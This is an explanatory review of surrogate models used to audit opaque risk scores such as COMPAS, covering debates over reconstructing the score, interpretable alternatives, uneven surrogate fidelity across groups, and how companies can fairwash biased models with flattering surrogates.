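A positive value means the risk associated with that age is higher in the scores than in the outcomes. To separate real differences from noise, the team refitted both models on many random subsets of the data and calculated a 95% confidence interval at each point on the curve. Each interval covers a single point rather than the whole curve, so a few will exclude zero by chance.

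The last step is to test whether the dataset lacks an important input. Suppose COMPAS uses unemployment, and unemployed people reoffend more often, but the dataset doesn't record who has a job. Both models' predictions will then be too low for unemployed people and too high for everyone else, so their errors will be correlated. A correlation near zero suggests that the dataset isn't missing an input that both affects the score and predicts reoffending. The test cannot detect a missing input that affects the score but doesn't predict reoffending. This is a serious gap, because such an input would be the hardest to justify.

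Tan and colleagues tried the method on two scores whose workings they partly knew. The first, a simple formula for finding weapons in New York police stops, gives three points for a suspicious object and one point for each of two other signs. The student recovered these points exactly and gave every other input zero. The second was the Chicago score. The police had released 16 inputs and said that the score used only eight of them. The student gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex, although some of them helped the benchmark model predict shootings.

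They also audited the credit ratings of Lending Club, an online lender. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008 than in later years, but the change was much smaller in the student than in the benchmark. They suggest the lender may have been slow to update its model during the housing crisis.

The table shows fidelity as root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of the student's errors, with large errors counting for more. The additive model here has no terms for pairs of inputs.

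| Score | Range | Linear student | Additive student | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| New York stops | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The additive student's RMSE of 2.0 is poor on a ten-point scale. If COMPAS scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, predicting the average for everyone would give an RMSE of 2.87, so the student's R² would be only about 0.5. A more complex student did not help, and more data barely helped. Adding 3,000 people to the training set lowered the RMSE from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the set to 1,000 raised it only to 2.1.

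The most likely reason is that ProPublica's data lack something COMPAS uses. In the missing-input test, the two models' errors had a weak but clearly nonzero correlation for COMPAS, between 0.10 and 0.13, compared with at most 0.03 for the other three scores. The errors could also be correlated if both additive models missed the same interaction between inputs, but a random forest can capture interactions and it matched COMPAS no better.

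With that caveat, the curves for COMPAS agreed with the benchmark on prior offences and on most ages. They differed on race, where the student rated black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than their later arrests supported. It also overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for men. Tan and colleagues note that the arrests may reflect discrimination, which would bias the benchmark too.

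None of this shows that COMPAS has race as an input. The team gives the student race even when the teacher may not have it, because otherwise the student would spread any racial difference across correlated inputs, where an auditor would struggle to see it. The race term measures the difference in scores between people who are alike on the other recorded inputs. Unrecorded inputs, such as the answers to the employment questions, could produce the whole difference.

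### How an age effect can look like a race effect

Even if a surrogate has all the score's inputs, it can be wrong about race because it models the effect of age incorrectly. ProPublica's regression groups defendants into three age bands, so it treats a man of 26 and a man of 44 the same. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 6 for people aged 25 to 34 and 4 for people aged 35 to 45. If the middle band contains 100 black and 100 white defendants, and the black defendants are younger on average, the regression can attribute to race a difference in scores that comes from age.

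| Defendants | Aged 25–34 (score 6) | Aged 35–45 (score 4) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70 | 30 | 5.4 |
| White | 40 | 60 | 4.8 |

A surrogate that uses only age band and race fits best when it adds 0.6 points for black people, although the score does not use race. If the auditor splits the age band at 35, the race term falls to zero. A fidelity check would not reveal the mistake, because the race term slightly improves fidelity, lowering the RMSE from 0.99 to 0.95.

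Rudin and colleagues argue that something like this happened to ProPublica. In the formula in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the raw score falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. Rudin and colleagues tested this by plotting raw scores against age and looking at the bottom edge of the points. If every other item can only add risk, the people on that edge should be those whose other items add nothing, so the edge should show the effect of age alone. With the published formula, it would be a straight line.

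The edge falls more steeply at younger ages. For the general score, it falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. The slope changes more for the violence score, from 0.205 points a year before age 22 to 0.026 after 48. Broad age bands fit such a curve badly, especially among the young.

The team then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race. Adding race reduced the error only slightly. For the general score, the RMSE fell from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 for boosted trees. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

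However, a small improvement in overall fit can hide a sizeable difference between groups. If half the defendants were black, half were white and race was unrelated to the other inputs, a gap of 0.22 points between the two groups would produce exactly the fall seen in the linear model's RMSE when race is added. The age curve falls by the same amount over four years for a defendant in his twenties. The racial difference may therefore not be negligible, even though surrogates with and without race fit about equally well.

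The reconstruction also rests on assumptions that only Northpointe could check, and Rudin and colleagues accept that they cannot verify them. One is that at almost every age, at least one person in the data has the lowest possible risk on every part of the questionnaire, including 22 items on work, education and drug use that the team did not have. An earlier version of the paper (2018) wrongly described ProPublica's regression as linear in age, and the published version corrects this.

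Rudin and colleagues argue that Tan and colleagues' additive student model probably has the right form, but that its age curve will absorb the effect of any missing input correlated with age. Tan and colleagues' model assigns low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, whereas Rudin and colleagues' curve peaks at those ages. Both teams used the Broward scores, so at least one surrogate is wrong about how COMPAS treats the youngest adults.

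In another partial reconstruction, the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin attributed about 60% of the COMPAS violence score to age. Wendy Sawyer of the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, summarises their work in *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018). A judge may regard youth as a reason for leniency, then see a young defendant labelled "high risk" without knowing that youth is the main reason for the label.

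### The replies

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes Northpointe's response that the formula in its guide was informal and left out "appropriate variable transformations". This comes close to conceding that the effect of age is not linear. The company also said that it counts arrests, whereas the team had used charges. When the team switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Their original finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore have been partly an error in their surrogate, caused by using charges.

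A more basic reply is that some evidence of unfairness needs no surrogate. Larson and colleagues compared COMPAS scores with later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black people and 48% of white people as low risk. These figures do not depend on the shape of the age curve. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova made the general point in her commentary, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020). According to Rudin and colleagues, she cited studies of health care and face recognition in which simple statistics exposed unfair treatment without access to the model's workings. She also argued that a public formula is not enough, because a score is only one part of a judge's decision.

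Rudin and colleagues dispute what the error rates mean. They point out that the rates don't account for age or criminal history, and that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by the same measure. This shows that the disparity can arise without race as an input. But a court may still object to a tool that flags black defendants who don't reoffend about twice as often as white defendants who don't.

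The two sides were answering different questions. The regression was meant to explain why the scores differ, which required the right inputs and the right functional form. Error rates show who is affected by the mistakes and can be calculated from the scores and outcomes alone. But they depend on accurate records of reoffending, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime.

### Rudin's case for replacing opaque models

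Drawing on disputes like this one, Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it would be the original model and nobody would need the opaque version. If an explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. She concludes that people should use a model they can read in the first place for high-stakes decisions.

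The first step is sound, except that a perfect copy can exist and still be too large to read, as the exact trees described earlier show. The 90% figure is in one way too generous to surrogates, because a surrogate can match the original's predictions for different reasons. Rudin points out that a surrogate might predict an arrest "because they are black" when the original used age and prior offences, and it would still count as agreeing. But an imperfect surrogate can still answer a narrow question, as the Chicago student did when it identified the unused inputs. Many surrogates also fit about equally well, so anyone who wants to mislead can choose one that makes the original look better than it is. Researchers have tried this, partly on COMPAS data, and a later section covers their work.

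Rudin also has practical objections to opaque scores. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to allow for it separately, which is hard without knowing how many points the other factors are worth. Data-entry errors are another problem. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. The chance is 23% for the 26 items that affect a recidivism score and 3% for a model with three inputs. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole after a miscalculated score. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed the result, because the formula was secret.

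Her proposed alternative for Broward County is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS found in the data:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that its error rates on the Broward data are similar to those of COMPAS. It was trained on arrests, not COMPAS scores, so it is a competitor to COMPAS, not a surrogate for it. She and her colleagues later said they do not recommend using this list, but that its readers can see what to criticise.

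Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are generally less accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful inputs such as age or number of arrests. Her theoretical argument rests on the Rashomon set, which is all the models that predict a given dataset nearly as well as the best one. When the data are limited and noisy, this set is often large and varied, so it probably contains a simple model. That isn't guaranteed, though, and finding a simple model that predicts well can take a lot of computation.

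She adds that readable models can lead to better data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results to find and correct errors in the records.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable models perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review she co-wrote, proposes a stricter rule that bans opaque models unless the deployer can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. Such proof is close to impossible, and the review acknowledges that the rule would rarely, if ever, permit an opaque model. A later section examines economists' case for allowing complex models in lending.

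COMPAS is an odd test of this argument because it may not be complicated. Rudin says its documentation suggests the formula would be readable if Northpointe published it. A neural network stays unreadable even after its owner publishes every weight. The surrogates discussed above were attempts to get around a trade secret, and publishing the COMPAS formula would make them unnecessary.

### How accurate the simple models are

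The most thorough comparison is *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), by Wang, Han and colleagues, including Rudin. They trained models on 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. The table gives AUCs for predicting any new offence within two years.

| Model | Type | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Opaque | 0.655 | 0.759 |
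| Random forest | Opaque | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Curves | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| RiskSLIM | Points | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment | Points, already in use | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | Secret | 0.631 | not available |

RiskSLIM is a program that finds short scoring systems. Its model for Broward is short enough for a judge to memorise. It gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more prior misdemeanour charges and one for any charge in the last three years. A total of 0, 1, 2 or 3 points means a 12%, 27%, 50% or 73% chance of a new charge.

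The explainable boosting machine supports Rudin's claim, since it matched the opaque models in Broward and came within 0.008 of the best one in Kentucky. The short scoring system did worse in Kentucky, where it scored 0.051 below boosted trees, a loss of about a fifth of their advantage over guessing. But the explainable boosting machine is harder to read than a points system, because a user may have to study a curve for every input. Whether a court has to give up performance to get an interpretable model therefore depends on how much it expects a judge to take in.

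COMPAS did no better in Broward than models with far fewer inputs. The differences are small, though, given that the AUCs typically varied by about 0.02 from one part of the data to another. The comparison also favours the new models, because they were trained on data from Broward defendants, whereas Northpointe appears to have developed COMPAS for people on parole.

Risk models can lose accuracy outside the region where they were trained. When Wang and colleagues trained models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.612, boosted trees 0.617 and RiskSLIM 0.568, all below COMPAS. Part of the drop may come from differences in the records, since the Kentucky data counted only charges that led to a conviction. Still, a county that replaced COMPAS with a simple model from another state could lose accuracy. Wang and colleagues recommend training a separate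 model for each place and updating it regularly.

Recidivism data also has limits as evidence about other decisions. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, warn that researchers often use ProPublica's dataset as a general benchmark without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice. The models that Wang and colleagues compared used little beyond age and criminal history. Such inputs offer few complicated patterns for an opaque model to find, so its failure to outperform interpretable ones is weak evidence about tasks with richer data. Rudin extends her claim to images, citing networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are about as accurate as the originals. But AsymMirai, which she helped to develop, was less accurate than Mirai and only partly readable.

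## When a surrogate is less faithful for some groups than others

Nobody knows whether AsymMirai copies Mirai as well for Black women as for White women. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked whether surrogates that predict income, exam results, deaths and reoffending are equally faithful for different groups. None of these surrogates was built to mislead, unlike those in the next section.

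### Two measures of uneven fidelity

Write F for the student's agreement with the teacher over everyone, and F(g) for its agreement within group g. The team's two measures are:

largest shortfall = the highest value, over all groups, of F − F(g)

mean difference = the average, over all pairs of groups, of |F(g) − F(h)|

An invented example shows how they work.

| Group | People | Student matches teacher | Agreement |
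|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| B | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| C | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The largest shortfall is 12 points, from 92% fidelity overall to 80% in group C. The pairs of groups differ by 5, 15 and 10 points, a mean difference of 10. An auditor who saw only the 92% would not know that the student disagrees with the original model about one person in five in group C.

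With only two groups, the largest shortfall equals the mean difference multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population, so it looks small when the worse-served group is the majority.

Besides label agreement, the team applied both formulas to AUC, which here measures how well the student's scores rank the people the teacher says yes to above those it says no to. They also used the mean error, meaning the student's output minus the teacher's, and proved that it has an exact link to discrimination:

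student's parity gap − teacher's parity gap = mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 2

If the student scores both groups two points too high, the parity gap stays the same. The e/p bound described earlier gives the worst case, and this formula gives the actual misstatement. But an auditor who can calculate the misstatement already has the teacher's outputs for each group, and can calculate the teacher's parity gap directly from them.

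### How large the differences were

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network as teachers on each of four datasets. They used half of each dataset for the teachers, 30% for the students, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Two of the four explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, were local. SHAP divides the teacher's output for one case into a contribution from each input. The other two methods were global students, a generalised additive model and a small decision tree. No model received the person's sex or race as an input.

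The table gives the mean difference in label agreement for the neural network teachers, in percentage points, with the largest shortfall in brackets. The last column is the teacher's own parity gap.

| Dataset | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Tree | Teacher's parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, 48,842 people) | Sex | 20.6 (6.9) | 2.4 (0.8) | 3.4 (1.1) | 16.1 |
| Law students (passing the bar, 20,427) | Race, 5 groups | 12.2 (21.4) | 7.3 (13.5) | 7.4 (11.5) | 13.7 |
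| Intensive care (death, 21,139) | Sex | 1.4 (0.8) | 2.2 (1.2) | 2.0 (1.1) | 2.0 |
| Defendants (reoffending, 6,150) | Race, 2 groups | 2.4 (0.9) | 0.6 (0.2) | 2.3 (0.9) | 21.8 |

The paper's introduction reports differences between groups of up to 7%. This is consistent with its AUC results for LIME but far below the 20.6-point difference in label agreement. For the logistic regression teachers, which are easier to copy, no mean difference in label agreement exceeded 4.5 points.

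SHAP necessarily showed no differences between groups, because its contributions add up to exactly the teacher's output. When the team limited the explanations to fewer inputs, which makes them easier to read, differences appeared for SHAP too and tended to grow for LIME.

Men were the worse-served group in the 20.6-point difference on Adult. The largest shortfall is a third of the mean difference, so the worse-served group must be about two-thirds of the data, as men are in Adult. Much of the difference may also come from how often the teacher predicts a high income for each group. The teacher predicts a low income 16.1 points more often for women than for men, so a student that predicted a low income for everyone would show a 16.1-point difference in fidelity without having learned anything.

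The other measures support this reading. For the same teacher and LIME, the difference was 3.0 points in AUC and 0.8 points in mean error. By the formula above, LIME misstated the gap between men's and women's average scores by less than one point. An auditor who turned LIME's scores into yes-or-no decisions could still get the gap badly wrong. This is also a hard test for LIME, because the team scored it only at the case being explained, where Burger found a local surrogate can fit worse than in the surrounding area.

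A follow-up study, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), applied LIME to neural networks trained on Adult and found smaller differences between the sexes, of about 7 to 8 points. It used larger networks and different LIME settings, so the size of the difference seems to depend heavily on such choices.

### Where the differences come from

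If neither the teacher nor the student sees a person's sex, a real difference in how often they disagree about men and women can arise only when the inputs partly predict sex and the teacher is harder to copy on inputs more common in one group. If the inputs carried no information about sex, men and women would have the same mix of inputs, so the teacher and student would disagree equally often about both.

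Balagopalan and colleagues found that the other inputs predicted sex or race better than chance in all four datasets. They then retrained the models using only inputs with no measurable link to the group. In the intensive-care data, the difference in label agreement fell from about 2 points to at most 0.6. But the new teachers predicted death for only about 3% of patients, and a surrogate can easily agree with a teacher that gives almost everyone the same answer. The tree's difference in AUC was still as high as 6.6 points. In the law-student data, the remaining inputs were so weak that each model gave everyone the same answer until the team rebalanced the outcomes in the training data. The experiment fits the explanation, but the results could also reflect the new teachers' weaker ability to distinguish between outcomes.

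The team also suggests that fidelity differs most between groups when the teacher is least fair. The table contradicts this if fairness means a small parity gap, since the teacher trained on the reoffending data has the largest gap and some of the smallest differences in fidelity. The pattern does hold if fairness means similar accuracy across groups. The neural networks' accuracy differed between groups by 11 to 12 points on the Adult and law student datasets, and by about 2 points on the other two. Perhaps the people whose outcomes are hard to predict are also those for whom the teacher's predictions are hard to copy.

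When the team trained a fairer teacher on the law students, the tree's mean difference fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. Part of that fall occurred because the team had rebalanced the outcomes for the original teacher but not for the fairer one. Without rebalancing, the mean difference with the original teacher was 3.9 points.

Mhasawade and colleagues tested causes one at a time on simulated data, again using LIME. Letting the same input predict the outcome differently in each group had the largest effect, producing a difference in faithfulness of up to 27.6 points when the neural network could not see which group a person belonged to, and 5.9 when it could. Removing part of one group's range from the training data produced a difference of up to 4.5 points. Reducing a group's share of the training data, or omitting a relevant input, produced no more than 1.6 points each. On the Adult dataset,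 however, hiding the person's sex slightly reduced the difference, from 7.8 to 6.7 points.

If this is right, collecting more data on a small group may not help much. Consistent with this, LIME's difference was still 19.1 points after Balagopalan and colleagues gave the neural network equal numbers of men and women from Adult.

Two later studies extend the work to text. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applied six attribution methods to five language models and tested whether the explanations were equally good for both genders. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, and 54.8% showed a considerable one. Differences persisted in models trained only on pairs of sentences that were identical except for gendered words, so biased training data cannot be the whole cause. But those models' task was to identify the gender,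 so a difference between genders is also a difference between the two possible answers. The study's faithfulness measures also track how a model's output changes when words are hidden, not whether a surrogate matches the model it imitates.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied language models that turn SHAP values into written explanations for people such as rejected loan applicants. Some explanations were less faithful for one group because certain input values, more common in that group, led the models to make plausible but false statements. Hiding the protected attribute did not solve this, but using a more faithful language model did. The cause is similar in tabular data, where a surrogate copies the model poorly at particular inputs that are more common in some groups than others.

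### Attempts to train more even students

Balagopalan and colleagues tried a method called Just Train Twice on LIME. It fits the local linear model once, finds the sampled points where that model disagrees with the teacher, then refits with extra weight on those points. The method needs no group labels, which suits LIME because LIME's sampled points are synthetic and have no sex or race. With neural network teachers, it reduced the AUC differences on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. Differences of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases, including on the Adult dataset.

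For the trees, the team duplicated cases from smaller groups until every group was the same size. This helped with the neural network on the intensive-care data, made things substantially worse with the logistic regression on the same data, and did little in most other cases. Neither method noticeably reduced overall fidelity, so an auditor can try either one, but has to measure the result again afterwards.

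### A simulation of the consequences

To estimate the harm, the team simulated an admissions officer at a law school who sees a prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar, along with an explanation. They assumed the following chances that the officer decides correctly:

| | Faithful explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Teacher is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

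A poor explanation can help when the teacher is wrong, because it may make the officer suspicious. The team held average fidelity at 85% and varied the shortfall for one sex from 0 to 15 points. Larger shortfalls led to larger differences in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women. They estimated that uneven explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year.

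The effect is small and follows from the assumptions. When the teacher is right 90% of the time, the officer is right about 90.0% of the time with faithful explanations and 87.8% with poor ones, so a 10-point difference in fidelity between two groups changes decision accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The figures for faithful explanations come from an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews, while those for poor explanations are guesses the team considered plausible. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that only studies with real users could confirm the result.

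### How many people a group needs

An audit should report fidelity for every group, not just the one where the auditor expects it to be lowest. On Adult, LIME was least faithful for men, and in the law student data the racial group with the lowest fidelity was usually neither the largest nor the smallest. Combinations of groups matter too, because explanations can be stable for women and for Black people but unstable for Black women, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) warn in *MESD*. Balagopalan and colleagues left out such combinations because the groups would have been too small.

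If a student model agrees with its teacher on 90% of a group, the usual 95% margin of error for that rate is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), where n is the number of people tested in the group.

| People tested | Expected disagreements | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | ±11 points |
| 100 | 10 | ±6 points |
| 400 | 40 | ±3 points |
| 900 | 90 | ±2 points |
| 3,500 | 350 | ±1 point |

The formula is unreliable when there are few disagreements. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use a large-sample test of approval rates only if each group has at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals. Otherwise they use a Bayesian interval, which works for any sample size but is wide for small groups. Applied to fidelity, their rule would require 30 disagreements in each group, or about 300 people at 90% agreement and 1,500 at 98%. *Same Model, Different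 People* (2026) sets a lower minimum for its own audits, reporting a group's approval rate if the group has at least 100 test records. With 100 records and 90% agreement, the margin of error is 6 points, too wide to detect most of the differences in the table of results above.

A few hundred people per group is a reasonable minimum, and an auditor who wants to detect a 2-point difference needs well over a thousand. Samples this large are easier to collect for measuring fidelity than for measuring accuracy. Fidelity compares two models' outputs, so an auditor who can query the teacher can include people whose actual outcomes are unknown.

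Small groups also inflate the summary measures. Sampling noise makes groups look different even when they are not, and neither taking the largest gap nor averaging absolute differences cancels it out. Suppose a student's true agreement is 90% in each of five groups, and an auditor tests 40 people from each. The mean absolute difference between groups will average about 5 points, although the true value is zero.

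Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this upward bias affects all the common summaries of differences between groups. They propose using the variance between groups and subtracting the part due to sampling:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error

On the Adult dataset, a difference between racial groups in a model's true-positive rate seemed significant but was not after the full correction, which also adjusts the confidence interval. *AgentFairBench* (2026) corrects a related mistake in tests of AI agents. An earlier analysis had compared the spread across six groups with the noise between two runs, although six draws of pure noise spread 2.25 times as widely as two. When the comparison used equal numbers of groups and runs, 22 of 40 results were at or below the noise level.

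Balagopalan and colleagues did not apply such a correction. The results for their logistic regression teachers barely vary across the five reruns, which suggests that every rerun used the same test set. If so, the margins they report reflect randomness in training but not in who was tested. This matters most for the law students, whose test set had about 2,040 people in five groups, so a group making up 2% of it would have had about 41 people.

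Popoola and Sheppard handle small groups by pulling their estimates towards the average. They apply this to the stability of explanations, but it works for agreement too. For a group of n people, the group's own figure gets a weight of n/(n + λ) and the average gets the rest. With λ = 50, a group of 25 with 80% agreement in a population averaging 92% gets an estimate of 88%. This reduces noise, but when a small group really is badly served, it makes the gap look smaller, so an audit should also give the raw figure and its interval.

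### Why equal fidelity does not show that the teacher is fair

The clearest example comes from the reoffending data, where the logistic regression's rate of positive predictions differed by 22.1 points between the two racial groups. LIME reproduced this disparity, so it matched the model almost perfectly for both groups, with a mean difference of 0.3 points in label agreement between them.

A surrogate can also be unequally faithful to a model with only a small parity gap. On the intensive-care data, the logistic regression's parity gap between the sexes was only 1.4 points, but the tree that imitated it had an AUC difference of 8.1. A company that reports equal fidelity across groups has shown only that its surrogate is about equally reliable for each. To find out whether the teacher treats the groups equally, an auditor still has to compare the teacher's own decisions and errors.

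## Fairwashing: surrogates built to make a biased model look fair

The surrogates in the previous section were uneven by accident, but a company that builds its own can choose one whose errors make its model look fairer. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the practice broadly as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. With surrogates, it means presenting a readable model that has high fidelity to the teacher but much lower measured unfairness, though the definition sets no minimum fidelity.

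Aïvodji and colleagues consider a company that faces complaints from rejected applicants or questions from an auditor. The company keeps using the teacher and hands over the surrogate as its explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues use the term "suing group" for the people affected by the decisions that need explaining.

### Searching for a flattering surrogate

Many rule lists match a given teacher about equally well, and some of them treat groups more equally than others. The team's program, LaundryML, looks for lists that minimise

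(1 − β) × disagreement + β × parity gap + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of the suing group on whom the list and the teacher differ. With β at zero, the result is an ordinary surrogate, and raising β gives more weight to looking fair. The program adapts CORELS, which produced the three-rule list for Broward County. After finding the best list, the program bans one of that list's conditions and searches again, repeating this until it has 50 candidates from which the company can pick whichever suits it.

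The team tried this on random forests trained on the Adult income data and on ProPublica's Broward County data. For the Broward County data, the teacher was a forest that predicts reoffending, not COMPAS itself. The team chose the most faithful surrogate from the candidates with at most half the teacher's parity gap.

| Data | Groups | Teacher's parity gap | Surrogate's parity gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
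| Adult | Sex | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Broward | Race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The Adult surrogate might well satisfy an auditor. The Broward surrogate should raise questions, because it disagrees with the original model on one person in four. By the e/p bound from the first section, however, hiding 7.2 points of unfairness when the smaller group is a third of the population requires disagreement on only 2.4% of people. Most of the remaining disagreement on Adult probably comes from approximating a forest with a short list of rules.

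Aïvodji and colleagues also ran a tool that ranks inputs by their influence on a model. On the Adult data, sex ranked second for the teacher and last for the surrogate. On the Broward data, race dropped from fifth to thirteenth.

A single decision is even easier to fairwash. LaundryML fits its lists to the tenth of the suing group most similar to the person concerned, and the chosen list has to match the teacher only on that person. With β at 0.9, it found a list with no parity gap for each of 2,634 women whom the Adult teacher had classed as low earners. For each of 285 black defendants, it found one with at most half the teacher's gap. This test is easy to pass, because a list that refuses everyone in the neighbourhood has no parity gap and agrees with the refusal, so matching the teacher on one decision proves little.

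### Does the deception hold for new people and new models?

A surrogate tailored to one group of complainants might fail on another. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this on four datasets, with four kinds of teacher, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of unfairness. For each of 300 limits on unfairness, they found the surrogate within that limit that disagreed least with the teacher. The table shows the results for logistic regression surrogates with less than half the teacher's unfairness.

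| Dataset | Groups | Teachers' parity gap | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Sex | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Bank Marketing (subscribing to a deposit) | Age | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| Broward (reoffending) | Race | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Default Credit (missed payments) | Sex | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

The surrogates reach these fidelity figures for every combination of teacher and unfairness measure that the team shows, and surrogates fitted with no limit on unfairness have similar fidelity. The last row matters least because there was hardly any gap to hide.

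The deception mostly held for people outside the suing group. On a held-out sixth of each dataset, the surrogates' fidelity and unfairness were similar to those on the suing group, and only a minority lost much fidelity. An auditor who tests the surrogate on a second group of people would therefore miss most of the manipulation. This is unsurprising, because fitting a surrogate under a fairness limit is the same task as training a fair model, and the methods for that are meant to work on new people.

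The surrogates often worked for other teachers too, so a company could update its model and keep the old explanation. In the paper's main example, a surrogate fitted to a neural network trained on Adult agreed with it 95% of the time and with three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time. But this is a mild test, because the limit was a 5-point difference in false-positive rates and the teachers' own difference was only about 6 points. The four teachers were also about equally accurate, so they would have agreed on most people anyway. In other combinations, the surrogate broke the limit when paired with a new teacher.

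Because fidelity is a weak test for fairwashing, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much choice the company had. The auditor finds the lowest and highest parity gaps among all surrogates of a given form and fidelity. If even the lowest is close to the teacher's gap, the company could not have picked a surrogate that looks much fairer than the teacher. The range was wider on Adult than on the Broward data, which is consistent with the manipulated surrogates' higher fidelity on Adult.

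### Leaving out the inputs that people object to

A surrogate can also mislead without changing the measured gap, by using different inputs from the teacher's. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still leave out an input that people would object to.

They then tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender. The facts they most wanted a model to use were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

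Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They made it a set of readable rules so they could show it directly to some participants. They also built three surrogates for it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy |
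|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with both | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with neither | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the wanted facts only | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per version, one answer changes a percentage by roughly ten points, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little. The jump from about 10% to 70% or more is too large to attribute to chance, and it happened even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed only correlations. The students' written reasons also centred on whether race and gender appeared.

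The remaining six students could query the model interactively, for example to check how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. That is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that interactive explanations solve the problem.

This deception needs a different check from LaundryML's. A surrogate with 98% fidelity nearly always agrees with the model about which defendants are risky, so counting its predictions by race would reveal most of any large disparity, though someone who only reads the rules would miss it. The same count doesn't work for LaundryML's surrogates, because their predictions make the model look fairer than it is.

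Companies can also be selective with true statements. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) considers explanations that tell people what change would have reversed a decision about them. There are usually several valid explanations, and the company can choose which to give. It might tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the outcome, without mentioning that a different postcode would have been enough too.

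### Checking fidelity group by group

The obvious defence is to make companies publish the surrogate's fidelity for each group. To measure this, an auditor needs the teacher's and the surrogate's decisions on the same sample of people, along with each person's group. A company can evade this check by spreading the disagreements between the two models evenly across the groups, as in this invented example.

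| | Group A (500 people) | Group B (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher approves | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) |
| Surrogate approves | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) |
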